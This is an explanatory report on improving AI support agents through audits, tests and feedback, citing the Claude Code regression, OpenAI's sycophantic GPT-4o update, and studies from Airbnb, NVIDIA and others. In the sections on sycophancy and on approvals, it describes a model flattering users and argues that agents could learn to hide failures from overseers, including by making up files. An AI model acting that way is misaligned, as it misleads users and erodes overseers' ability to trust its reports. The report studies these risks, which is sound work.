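Girme and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time, for example by comparing prompts on the same model before comparing models with the same prompt. If the teacher adds one reminder to check dates carefully and another to follow company policy, and errors then fall, nobody will know which reminder helped.

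The new line makes the agent decide what counts as electrical, so it might wrongly refuse to take back a lampshade or a phone case. The teacher can check for this before any customer encounters it.

### Writing the tests

The teacher should add the kettle case to the test set before anyone edits the prompt, and check that the current version fails it. If that version passes, the test doesn't detect the fault.

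One test is too few, since an agent that refused every return would pass it. The teacher should also write tests for similar cases with different correct outcomes:

- a kettle returned after 20 days, which the agent should accept;
- a blanket returned after 45 days, which it should accept;
- a lampshade returned after 45 days, which it should accept;
- a kettle that stopped working after 45 days, which comes under the policy on faulty goods.

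Each test should specify the action and the facts the customer needs to hear, without requiring exact wording. Otherwise a harmless change in wording will fail the test.

These neighbouring cases are much better at exposing a regression than a large set of ordinary ones. Suppose the new line causes 10 wrong refusals a week, all among the 136 late returns of non-electrical goods. A test set of 500 random past cases would include about seven of these returns and have roughly a 40% chance of exposing the problem in one run. Twenty tests written for these returns would have a 78% chance.

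The team still needs to run the whole test set, but some old tests may now be wrong. The teacher has to correct any stored case that treats a 45-day kettle return as acceptable, or the new version will appear to have broken something.

### What the Claude Code tests missed

Part of the Claude Code problem came from a line in a prompt, and it shows how a test set can fail to detect a regression. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so engineers added a line limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. They tested the change for several weeks, found no regressions in the tests they ran and released it with the new model on 16 April.

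While investigating the complaints, the engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, a method known as ablation. In one test, a line lowered performance by 3% for both the new model and its predecessor. The engineers removed that line in the 20 April release.

Anthropic attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes. A 3% drop on one test is small and would be easy to overlook. In a test set of 200 cases, a drop of three percentage points means six extra failures, which could come from ordinary variation between runs. Running each case several times on both versions and comparing the results case by case makes a real drop easier to see.

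Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It will release changes that might make the agent less capable gradually, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before wider release. More of its staff will also use the public version, because their use had not initially reproduced the problems customers reported.

### Releasing the change and checking it

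The support desk could release its new prompt to a tenth of customers for a week. The new version would handle about 20 of the week's 200 late returns, and an auditor could read all of them in under two hours. If the agent were refusing to take back lampshades, the auditor would have a fair chance of noticing before the prompt went out to everyone. The company should keep the old version ready so that it can switch back at once.

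After the full release, the next audit should confirm that the errors have fallen. The usual random sample of 300 routine cases is a poor test of this. If the fix prevented 41 errors a week, the expected number of errors in the sample would drop only from six to about five. The company would need to grade about 15,000 cases from before the fix and 15,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change in the overall rate.

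Sampling the group where the errors were makes it much easier to tell whether the fix worked. Before the fix, a random 50 late returns contained 16 errors. Another random 50 would contain about six if the fix worked well, or about 15 if it barely worked. The random sample of all routine cases is still worth reading, because it may reveal side effects in places that nobody thought to check.

### What the fix is worth

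The value of the kettle fix depends on how many errors it removes and how many it creates. The rates below are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic:

| Invented fix | Old errors prevented per week | New errors caused per week | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 80% of the 64 errors | 51 | 10 | About 41 |
| Removes 20% of the 64 errors | 13 | 10 | About 3 |

The weaker result could happen if the agent often relied on an old help article instead of the prompt. If a fix introduces 10 new errors, it has to remove about 16% of the old ones to keep the total from rising.

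Suppose the work takes the following time, with reviewers at $40 an hour and an engineer at $80:

| Step | Reviewer hours | Engineer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Record the correction | A few minutes | 0 |
| Find the cause and read 50 similar cases | 6 | 0 |
| Write the tests | 2 | 0 |
| Change the prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Run the test set and read the failures | 2 | 0 |
| Release to a tenth of customers and read the results | 2 | 2 |
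| Read 50 cases after the full release | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 3 |

This costs about $880. If each routine error costs $15, as in the earlier example, the better fix saves about $618 a week and pays for itself in a week and a half. The weaker fix saves $42 a week and would take about 21 weeks to recover its cost, by which time the returns policy may have changed again.

Counting errors can also make a fix that loses money look worthwhile. If each wrongly refused return cost the company $60 because the customer stopped buying from it, the 10 new errors would cost $600 a week. The better fix would still save $168 a week, but the weaker one would lose about $400 a week despite reducing the number of errors.

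### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A company that trains its own model can also use feedback to change the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward signal, a score used in training to make higher-rated kinds of response more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates the effect of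 the ratings.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored tests of the model's behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI released an update that had good numbers even though a few experts had doubts, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trials were a weak safeguard because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had also used in training. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in them. A support desk would have the same problem if it tuned its agent to raise satisfaction scores and then used those scores to test it.

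The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It was sensible to change the prompt first and then remove the cause, and OpenAI could remove the cause because it still had an earlier version.

OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials looked good. The expert testers had noticed something that no existing test measured, so their unease was a reason to write a new test before releasing the update.

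### How approvals can train a system to seek approval

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training an agent on tired reviewers' approvals could cause a similar problem, even if nobody intends it, because the training would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers are less likely to check these carefully, so later approvals become even weaker evidence, and the next round of training makes the problem worse.

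They also say an agent could learn which failures its overseers tend to miss, and choose explanations or timing that hide problems. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files.

The paper supports each part of this loop with related research, but it doesn't measure the whole loop in a working system. The GPT-4o update is evidence that training on users' approval can go wrong, although those users were rating chat responses, not authorising actions. The risk is lower for a company that changes only its prompt, since a person reads each change, but that person may still keep whichever prompt has the highest approval rate.

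Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approval signals against independent measures of oversight quality. At the invented support desk, for example, a gatekeeper with a 13.6% catch rate would approve about 397 of the 400 high-risk proposals each week, about 17 of them wrongly. If the company stored all the approved proposals as examples of good service, about 4% of the answers in its new tests would be wrong, and these would be the kind of mistake the gatekeeper finds hardest to notice. The company should therefore store an approved case only after an auditor who does not know the gatekeeper's decision has also judged it correct.

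### Corrections that mislead

Edits can be misleading too. A support worker may change "Sorry about the kettle" to "We apologise for any inconvenience" because that is how they write. If the company treats the edit as a correction, the agent may learn one person's style, and a colleague may later edit it back. The form should ask whether the original was wrong or merely different from what the reviewer would have written. When experts disagree about whether an answer is right, Girme and colleagues advise settling the disagreement before automating anything.

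People who give feedback may also differ from those who don't. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting partly because some users complained that the agent thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its own tests suggested that the lower setting would make waits much shorter and the agent only slightly less intelligent. Other users then complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. Most users had kept the new default, so a change made partly in response to some users' complaints affected them too.

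The complaints about long waits were real, but they didn't show what most people would choose. That is harder to judge when there are many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the failed update, points out that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users.

Finally, a series of reasonable corrections can produce a contradictory prompt. One line might limit refunds to the damaged items, while another, added after a different complaint, might require the support agent to give upset customers whatever they ask for. The agent then has conflicting instructions when an upset customer with one cracked lamp asks for a refund on the whole order.

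New models create further work. *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, compares accumulated instructions to a debt because customers have to rewrite prompts and establish new baseline test results whenever a model changes. The firm doesn't measure how much work this takes, but the point is plausible, since an instruction that corrects one model's behaviour may be useless or harmful with its successor. Anthropic has told its engineers to restrict changes meant for one model to that model.

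The teacher should record why each line of the prompt was added and which tests cover it, and should occasionally try deleting old lines. If deleting a line changes no test results, the line may be unnecessary, or it may be preventing an error that nobody has written a test for. Deletions therefore need the same gradual release as additions.

### What the teacher needs

The teacher needs to know the work the agent does. An engineer can rewrite the returns line, but someone who has handled returns is more likely to think of the lampshade and the faulty kettle. Such people may be reluctant to help. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, found that automation imposed from above can cause job insecurity, fears of surveillance and resistance from the experts a company needs (quoted in TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift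 people’s jobs toward the tasks*). Some companies ended up with fragile or abandoned automations.

The study included only existing customers, so it leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave up, where resistance may have been worse. Staff at the support desk could reasonably worry that each correction brings the agent closer to replacing them. The company should tell staff how it will use their corrections, and should not use the records to rank them.

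The work also needs paid time. A gatekeeper who has to write tests between approvals will probably write few of them. Girme and colleagues describe a weekly review, which reserves time for a product manager to look at new kinds of failure and turn them into tests.

The correction form has to capture reasons and be quick to fill in. A gatekeeper could choose from a short list of reasons and add one sentence, and the harness could fill in the case number, the versions and the original output. One named engineer should own the fixes and have the authority to change the prompt and ask other teams to repair tools or documents.

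The person who made the correction should hear what happened to it, even if the company decided not to act. People who never hear back have less reason to report problems. In the invented example, the auditor might learn that the kettle case is now test 212 and that the new prompt went live on 28 October. Anthropic credits its Claude Code fixes to people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples, and it published an explanation of what had gone wrong.

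### How much staff time this takes

There is no good published figure for how many hours a teacher needs, but Anthropic has studied a broader kind of work among its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses "meta-work" to mean building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring the agents' work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the study, gives 29% as the highest figure for any group, for infrastructure staff.

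These figures are not shares of the working week, because an employee may spend much of the day away from interactive sessions, and a session can run while its user does something else. Business Today also reports that agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for a person. Meta-work includes far more than turning corrections into tests, such as writing specifications for several agents at once and having one agent review another. Since Anthropic builds AI agents and uses them heavily, its figures may be a poor guide for a company with a single support agent.

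The study is more informative about why people have to be selective. Hochstein gives its estimates of how long one person would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

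Reading all of it would take more than the 168 hours in a week, so engineers have to rely on samples, tests and summaries.

At least one team at Anthropic has taken on a role very close to the teacher's. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that product designers there used to write short texts for the website and greetings for the Claude app. In the spring they handed that writing to AI, and they now write the tests and prompts for it.

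## Whether review after the fact improves a system

A company that pays for audits and fixes expects its agent to get better. That expectation combines three claims:

1. Review finds errors that the company would otherwise have missed.
2. Somebody changes the system because of what the review found.
3. The changed system does better work than the old one.

Each claim can be true without the next one being true. An auditor at the hypothetical support desk might find the late kettle returns and describe them in a report that no engineer reads. Or an engineer might rewrite the instruction about returns, after which the agent starts wrongly refusing lampshade returns.

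A count of failures supports the first claim, and a record of changes supports the second. The third needs a comparison of the old and new versions on the same kind of cases, ideally with customers randomly assigned to one or the other.

### Airbnb's pilot

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot at Airbnb with 40 support staff, who are the "agents" of the title. The staff answered customers in the United States by message, and had hours to reply. For each message, software searched about ten thousand documents for relevant ones, and a language model used them to draft two replies. Staff answered the customer and recorded four kinds of annotation:

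- which draft was better, and by how much;
- whether they used a draft, and why;
- whether the documents behind the drafts were relevant;
- what knowledge was missing, such as a policy they had relied on but the software had not found.

They annotated more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each, and Airbnb reports that they stayed as productive as colleagues who did no annotation. Airbnb used the annotations to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write the drafts. Each update took weeks, compared with three months under the company's earlier method, in which people annotated old cases offline in spreadsheets and a labelling tool.

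This supports the first two claims well. For the third, Airbnb compared its original models with models trained on each kind of annotation:

| Measure | Original models | Trained on offline annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
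| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Recall@75 is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first 75 the software finds. Precision@8, the share of the eight top-ranked documents that are relevant, rose from just under three in eight to a little over three in eight.

Helpfulness is an automatic score that combines a model trained on the preferences of Airbnb's experts with GPT-4's answers to seven sets of instructions. Each part agrees with experts about 80% of the time. Citation correctness is the number of documents that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited. If the model cites the returns and refund policies and the person cites only the returns policy, the score is 0.5. Support staff judge response correctness by checking whether the reply is factually accurate and follows policy.

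Airbnb also reports that the adoption rate (how often staff used a draft) rose by 4.5% over the original models. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the new model's reply 60% of the time and the original's 33%.

### How much the live annotations added

The models trained on offline annotations also improved, so live annotation accounts for only part of the gain over the original models. Precision@8 rose by 0.053 in total, and offline annotations alone raised it by 0.037. They also account for more than half of the gains in helpfulness and response correctness, about half of the gain in recall, and two-fifths of the gain in citation correctness. Airbnb gives no adoption figure for the offline-trained models.

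Live annotation may be more valuable for its speed. Forty people annotating 11 cases a day each would finish 5,000 cases in less than 12 working days. A company that can update its models every few weeks can correct a mistake about a new policy while the policy is still in force. The pilot was too short to show whether frequent updates keep improving quality.

The table may also overstate the advantage of live annotation. Airbnb was testing its own system, and its test cases were the most recent tenth of the live-annotated data. The live-trained models were therefore tested on the same kind of labels they had been trained on, while the offline-trained models were not.

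Chance could also explain some of the differences. The live-trained models led the offline-trained ones by 1.4 percentage points in response correctness. If the test set held about 500 cases, the margin of error on that difference would be about four points either way. Running every model on the same cases narrows that margin, but Airbnb doesn't report margins for these scores.

The result also depends on filtering. Before training, a language model removed annotations that looked inconsistent or unreliable, which were 14.3% of the examples for the retrieval and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes the drafts. Without the filter, models trained on live annotations scored 0.670 for recall, 0.394 for precision and 0.112 for citation correctness, exactly the same as the offline-trained models. An exact match on all three is surprising, and somebody should check the figures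 before relying on them. If they are correct, live annotation had no advantage on these measures until Airbnb filtered the examples.

### What the support staff's annotations were good for

Staff preferences were a poor guide by themselves. In a separate comparison, Airbnb trained the writing model on drafts that staff had clearly preferred:

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
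|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Drafts that staff clearly preferred | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Only those that staff also used | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Part of the helpfulness score in the middle row reflects people's preferences, so the score has much the same weakness as the user trials of OpenAI's sycophantic update. The row may therefore not show a real trade of accuracy for helpfulness. Restricting the data to drafts that staff had used fixed the citation problem. Perhaps people check a reply more carefully when they are about to send it to a customer than when they are choosing between two replies.

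Airbnb also used about 2,000 cases to test whether staff should annotate during the conversation or afterwards. Reviewers checked whether each annotation matched what the worker had told the customer. For annotations about missing knowledge, agreement was 76.5% when staff wrote them during the conversation and 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. The other three kinds of annotation showed no clear difference. At the invented support desk, a worker could therefore note the missing returns policy straight away and fill in the rest of the correction form later.

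In a further experiment, models retrained on a mixture of old and new annotations ranked documents better than models retrained on new ones alone. Their precision@8 was 8% higher on old cases and 4% higher on recent ones, so learning only from the latest corrections may weaken older skills. In another, Airbnb's training raised the helpfulness score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 0.379 to 0.606, but raised that of a 70-billion-parameter model only from 0.632 to 0.644. A company that already uses a strong model may therefore gain less from this kind of training.

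Finally, the model's drafts always went through a person before reaching customers. The study measured the quality of the drafts, and better drafts may have saved staff effort without changing what customers received.

### NVIDIA's feedback study

Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, studied an assistant that serves more than 30,000 NVIDIA employees and answers questions on matters such as holidays, benefits and IT. Each week, about 800 people asked it roughly 2,000 different questions. In three months, users left 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down, a total of 1,224 ratings. If the weekly volume was steady, that is about one rating for every 21 questions.

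The researchers looked for the causes of the 495 thumbs-down ratings:

| Cause | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sent the question to the wrong specialist component | 26 | 5.25% |
| The assistant reworded the question wrongly before searching | About 16 | 3.2% |
| Everything else | 453 | 91.5% |

In one case, the assistant sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component that handles public holidays instead of the one that handles company policies. In another, it expanded "RESS", which stands for "Real Estate & Site Services", to "Resource Planning". The count of rewording errors is an estimate because the researchers checked only 250 of the 495 cases for these errors.

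They also had a language model look for questions sent to the wrong component. It flagged 140, but only 32 had been misrouted, so about 77% of its flags were false alarms. The paper reports that the model detected these errors with 77% accuracy, which seems inconsistent with those numbers.

NVIDIA then replaced the large model behind each of the two steps with a much smaller one, trained for the task:

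| Step | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a component | 96% | 96% | 0.26 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Rewording the question | 73.8% | 77.5% | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

The study is good evidence that users' ratings reveal faults and that engineers act on them, but much weaker evidence that the assistant gives better answers. Accuracy at choosing a component did not change, so the gain there was in speed and cost. Keeping accuracy the same was still an achievement, since the small model scored only 14% before training.

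NVIDIA measured the 3.7-point improvement in rewording on artificial questions. A larger model generated about 5,000, using four real failures as examples, and NVIDIA kept a tenth for testing. With 500 test questions, the margin of error on that improvement is about five points either way if the two results are treated as separate samples. The improvement may also be smaller on real questions from employees.

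Even removing every error of both kinds would have prevented only about 42 of the 495 thumbs-down ratings, or 8.5%. The two changes together cut about a second from a response time of around 12 seconds. NVIDIA does not report whether employees gave better ratings afterwards, which would have been the most direct test.

### Other evidence from customer support

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) comes closer to the third claim because it measures customer satisfaction. It describes ten successive versions of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. Failures in stored tests prompted each change. The agent's satisfaction score was 37 percentage points higher than that of the company's older support system.

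That figure compares a new agent with an old system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the later corrections. Some of the changes also gave the agent new abilities, such as reissuing a card without a person's help. The paper plots each version's failure rate in the stored tests against its satisfaction score, and presents the result as confirming that the two are related. This is useful evidence for test sets, although anything else that improved steadily over the same period would produce a similar pattern.

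*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a larger difference in errors for a support agent that learned from human operators' replies, some of them unreliable. Experts judged 747 conversations and found at least one consultation error in 25.9% of the control group's conversations and 9.3% of the trained agent's. These errors included actions and questions unrelated to the customer's needs. A separate check of 722 segments found critical errors in 0.7%. The result shows that an agent can learn from imperfect human examples. Because the agent learned from operators' ordinary work rather than from corrections made after a review, the result doesn't show how much an auditor would add.

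Training on more feedback can also make a model less accurate. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a customer support model that predicted the correct next action 76.0% of the time. Further training on preferences lowered that to 68.7% with one standard method and 70.0% with another.

### Whether users' complaints make good lessons

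Company studies rarely check whether the feedback itself caused an improvement. Retraining on almost any good examples may help, so a fair test compares retraining on lessons drawn from complaints with retraining on the same number of lessons chosen at random.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran this comparison at New York University, using public collections of chatbot conversations. They selected replies that users had complained about and had a stronger model write better ones, sometimes after seeing the complaint and sometimes from scratch. They then trained two smaller models on the new replies. As a control, they did the same with random replies.

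The results for one of the models, Vicuna, show the pattern:

| Training examples | Score on short questions | Score on harder requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random replies, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Replies with complaints, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Replies with complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The scores use different scales, and higher is better on both. Using the complaint gave the best result on short questions and the worst on harder requests, where the model ended up below its starting point. On the harder requests, learning from random replies worked at least as well as learning from complaints in every comparison. The researchers suggest that users already state clearly what they want in these requests, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

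Positive feedback was also a problem. In one of the collections, many of the prompts that led to it were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and users praised the model when it complied.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that user feedback is valuable and the scoring is at fault. They asked models to revise 1,000 real answers with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it in 53% and 26%. But when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

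The AI judge that decided whether a revision had fixed the problem may also have been unreliable. On the real conversations, it agreed only weakly with human annotators (kappa 0.24). On artificial examples, where the researchers had inserted a known mistake, agreement was much stronger (kappa 0.81), and complaints still raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%.

The two studies may both be right, because they tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint about an answer helps a model repair that answer. Liu and colleagues asked whether training on repaired answers makes a model better at other people's questions, which is what a company needs from a teacher. The later study gives a good reason to write tests with a specific correct outcome, since a judge asked only which of two replies is better might prefer a polite reply that accepts the 45-day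 kettle return.

A correction can also fail to change what a model does. *Feedback Friction* (2025) examined the errors that remained after models had received several rounds of high-quality feedback. A separate model classified between 62.8% and 100% of these errors, depending on the task, as failures to apply the feedback. The percentages cover only the remaining errors, so they don't mean that models ignore most corrections, and newer models may do better.

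### When polite customers teach the wrong lesson

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from users for weeks without anyone checking the results. Small language models did shopping and customer-service tasks for simulated users by day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The 127 runs lasted from two weeks to a simulated year.

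Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. One version of the system used a separate model to read users' reactions, but that model counted polite resignation ("thanks for trying") as success. Three of the version's five runs collapsed. A more careful version, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of its five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks. Its performance then declined slowly, apparently because it accepted too few lessons.

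The customer-service tasks most resemble the invented support desk. Customers could see the conversation but not the company's records, so they could not tell whether the agent had done what they asked. The system read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that the customer had thanked it for. A customer who hears that a refund is on its way will probably say thank you even if the payment system has rejected the refund.

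Across the 97 two-week shopping runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually ended up performing worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean that more failures always went with a worse result). The models were far smaller than those in most commercial agents and the users were simulated, so the decline may happen at a different speed in real use, but the risk from unchecked lessons probably remains.

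### Audit and feedback among health professionals

Researchers have tested review after the fact much more thoroughly in health care. The 2026 edition of Cochrane's systematic review *Audit and feedback* covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. In each trial, researchers measured how often health professionals, mostly doctors, followed good practice, then told them the results. Prescribing and ordering tests were the most common subjects.

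In 177 of the trials, the researchers compared professionals who received feedback with others who did not, which is a direct test of the third claim:

| Summary of the effect | Increase in good practice |
|---|---|
| Median | 2.7 percentage points |
| Middle half of results | 0.0 to 8.6 points |
| Weighted mean | 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2) |

If a group of doctors follows a recommendation with 60 of every 100 patients, the median effect would raise that to about 63, and the mean effect to about 66. At least a quarter of the measured outcomes showed no improvement. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate-certainty, and 39% of all the studies had a high risk of bias.

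Feedback tended to help more when:

- performance was poor to begin with;
- the results described the individual's own work, and compared it with top performers or a benchmark;
- a respected colleague who already knew the recipient took part;
- the feedback was interactive, as in a discussion, and came with help in responding to it;
- it included an action plan with specific advice;
- it came with other support, such as training or reminders.

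Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. Repeated feedback was unexpectedly associated with smaller effects, perhaps because researchers repeated it mainly where habits were hardest to change.

### What carries over to software

Feedback works differently on people and on software, so the figure of 2.7 points does not predict how much an audit would improve an AI agent. A doctor who reads an audit report may change some habits without anyone else's help. An agent stays the same until a person edits its prompt, documents, tools or model, so even a good audit has no effect if nobody makes those edits.

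A successful change to software can also have a larger effect than advice to doctors. A corrected returns policy applies to every conversation from the moment of release, whereas each doctor has to remember the advice with each patient. But a software change can break things that used to work. Trials of doctors provide little evidence about this risk, because a doctor told to prescribe fewer antibiotics for colds is unlikely to stop prescribing them for pneumonia.

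The findings about poor initial performance and specific plans probably do apply to AI systems. A company has more to gain from reviewing a group of cases where 32% are wrong than one where 1% are, and a report that names the faulty line and its owner is more likely to lead to a change than one that gives only an overall error rate.

The social findings apply to the people around the agent. The trials tested something very close to an audit of the hypothetical gatekeeper's decisions. The company could show each gatekeeper the share of errors they catch beside the best colleague's, and have an experienced refund worker go through the missed cases with them. The trials suggest that this would help a little on average, and more for gatekeepers who start out catching few errors.

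### Comparing the three roles at equal cost

No published study appears to have compared a gatekeeper, an auditor and a teacher on the same agent with the same budget. *ReplayRCA* (2026) addresses part of this question by measuring, in a simulated back office, how well failures can be diagnosed afterwards and how well a supervisor can intervene as they happen. Before each action that cannot be undone, the supervisor either lets the agent proceed or substitutes another action, and it may intervene only once per run. It is penalised for both wrongful interventions and missed mistakes. However, the live supervisor is an AI model, so the results are of little use in deciding how a company should divide its staff's hours. The benchmark also does not measure what a teacher's changes would achieve.

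A company could run the comparison itself by assigning customers at random to separate copies of its agent and giving each copy the same weekly hours of human work. The copies have to be separate because a change to a shared prompt would affect every group of customers. An auditor working alone would look nearly useless in such a trial, so it would be fairer to compare a copy whose overseers spend all their hours on approval with one whose overseers divide their hours between approving the riskiest actions, auditing and making fixes.

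The length of the trial would strongly affect the result. From the first week, a good gatekeeper in the invented example prevents $4 of loss for every dollar spent on approvals. The better version of the kettle fix costs about $880 once and saves $618 a week, so it returns 70 cents on the dollar in its first week. If it keeps working, its total return per dollar passes the gatekeeper's after about six weeks. A one-month trial would therefore favour approval, while a six-month trial could favour the fix if the returns policy did not change in the meantime.

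## Why organisations settle on approval alone

A company that judges its spending month by month has reason to prefer approval, because a gatekeeper prevents losses from the first week, while a fix may take weeks to pay for itself. Other likely reasons include missing tools, divided budgets, the law and fear of blame. No published survey appears to measure how many organisations stop at approval, so the number is unclear.

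### How companies oversee agents in use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned agents already in service or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies:

| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Answers |
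|---|---|---|
| The agent takes fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 |
| An AI model grades outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check outputs | 42% | 31 |
| The team has no test set | 75% | 20 interviews |

The step counts suggest that people are closely involved with most agents, but they don't measure approval. A support agent that looks up an order, answers the customer and waits for a reply also stops for a person after a few steps, though it isn't asking anyone to approve its work.

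The 74% figure also covers more than approval. It includes output checks by experts, operators and users, and some of those checks happen during development. With only 31 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 86%.

The interviews show that some teams clearly use gatekeepers. For example, one agent recommends a fix for a software problem, and engineers decide whether to carry it out. Teams whose agents deal with outside customers often require approval at critical steps.

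Some teams also sample outputs for review. Every interviewed team that used a model as a grader combined it with human review. Experts read the outputs the model was unsure about and a random share of those it was confident about. This is close to the stratified audit described earlier, though Pan and colleagues don't report how many outputs the experts read or what they found.

Teaching is harder to assess. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no test set, but they compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in service. A team can change its prompt after a complaint without storing a test, but then it can't easily check whether a later change brings the fault back.

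The study therefore supports the claim that most of the interviewed teams lacked something a teacher needs and many relied heavily on people checking outputs, but not the broader claim that most organisations only approve. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Respondents came largely through events and professional networks connected to the researchers, and agents have become much more capable since 2025. The survey reached people who build agents. A company that buys a finished agent may have fewer engineers to act on corrections, so approval-only oversight could be more common among buyers.

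Evidence from banking is thinner. In American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*, an adviser named Chabria describes agents that all work under "very direct supervision from a human manager". Part of the manager's job is to certify the agent's performance frequently, which sounds more like auditing than approving each action. This account comes from one person and covers only the banks Chabria works with.

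### Claude Code users who stop approving

Users of Anthropic's coding agent are moving away from approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing the agent to run some shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system that can delete files or change settings.

Many of these rules are very broad. About 5% of users allow any command, and another 43% allow anything written in a general-purpose language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two equivalent in practice, because a Python program can delete files just as a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

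Users seem to approve fewer actions manually as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

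That may be right, but there are other explanations. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. Users also have to notice a problem in time to interrupt, and their interruptions give no estimate of how many mistakes they missed.

Approval takes up individual users' own time, and they can turn it off in their settings. At a company, the manager who requires approval is often not the person who gives it, and that person can't turn it off. This difference could explain why approval persists in organisations while individuals abandon it, although nobody seems to have tested the idea.

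In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check the default for individual and small-team plans. Enterprise customers kept manual approval unless their administrators chose otherwise, because Anthropic wanted to give them time to review the change.

Some companies had already switched to the automatic check, including Gusto, a payroll software company, where tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action. Without the automatic check, those engineers could have ended up with weaker oversight than approval alone, because no one would have been acting as gatekeeper or auditor.

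### Approval comes with the product

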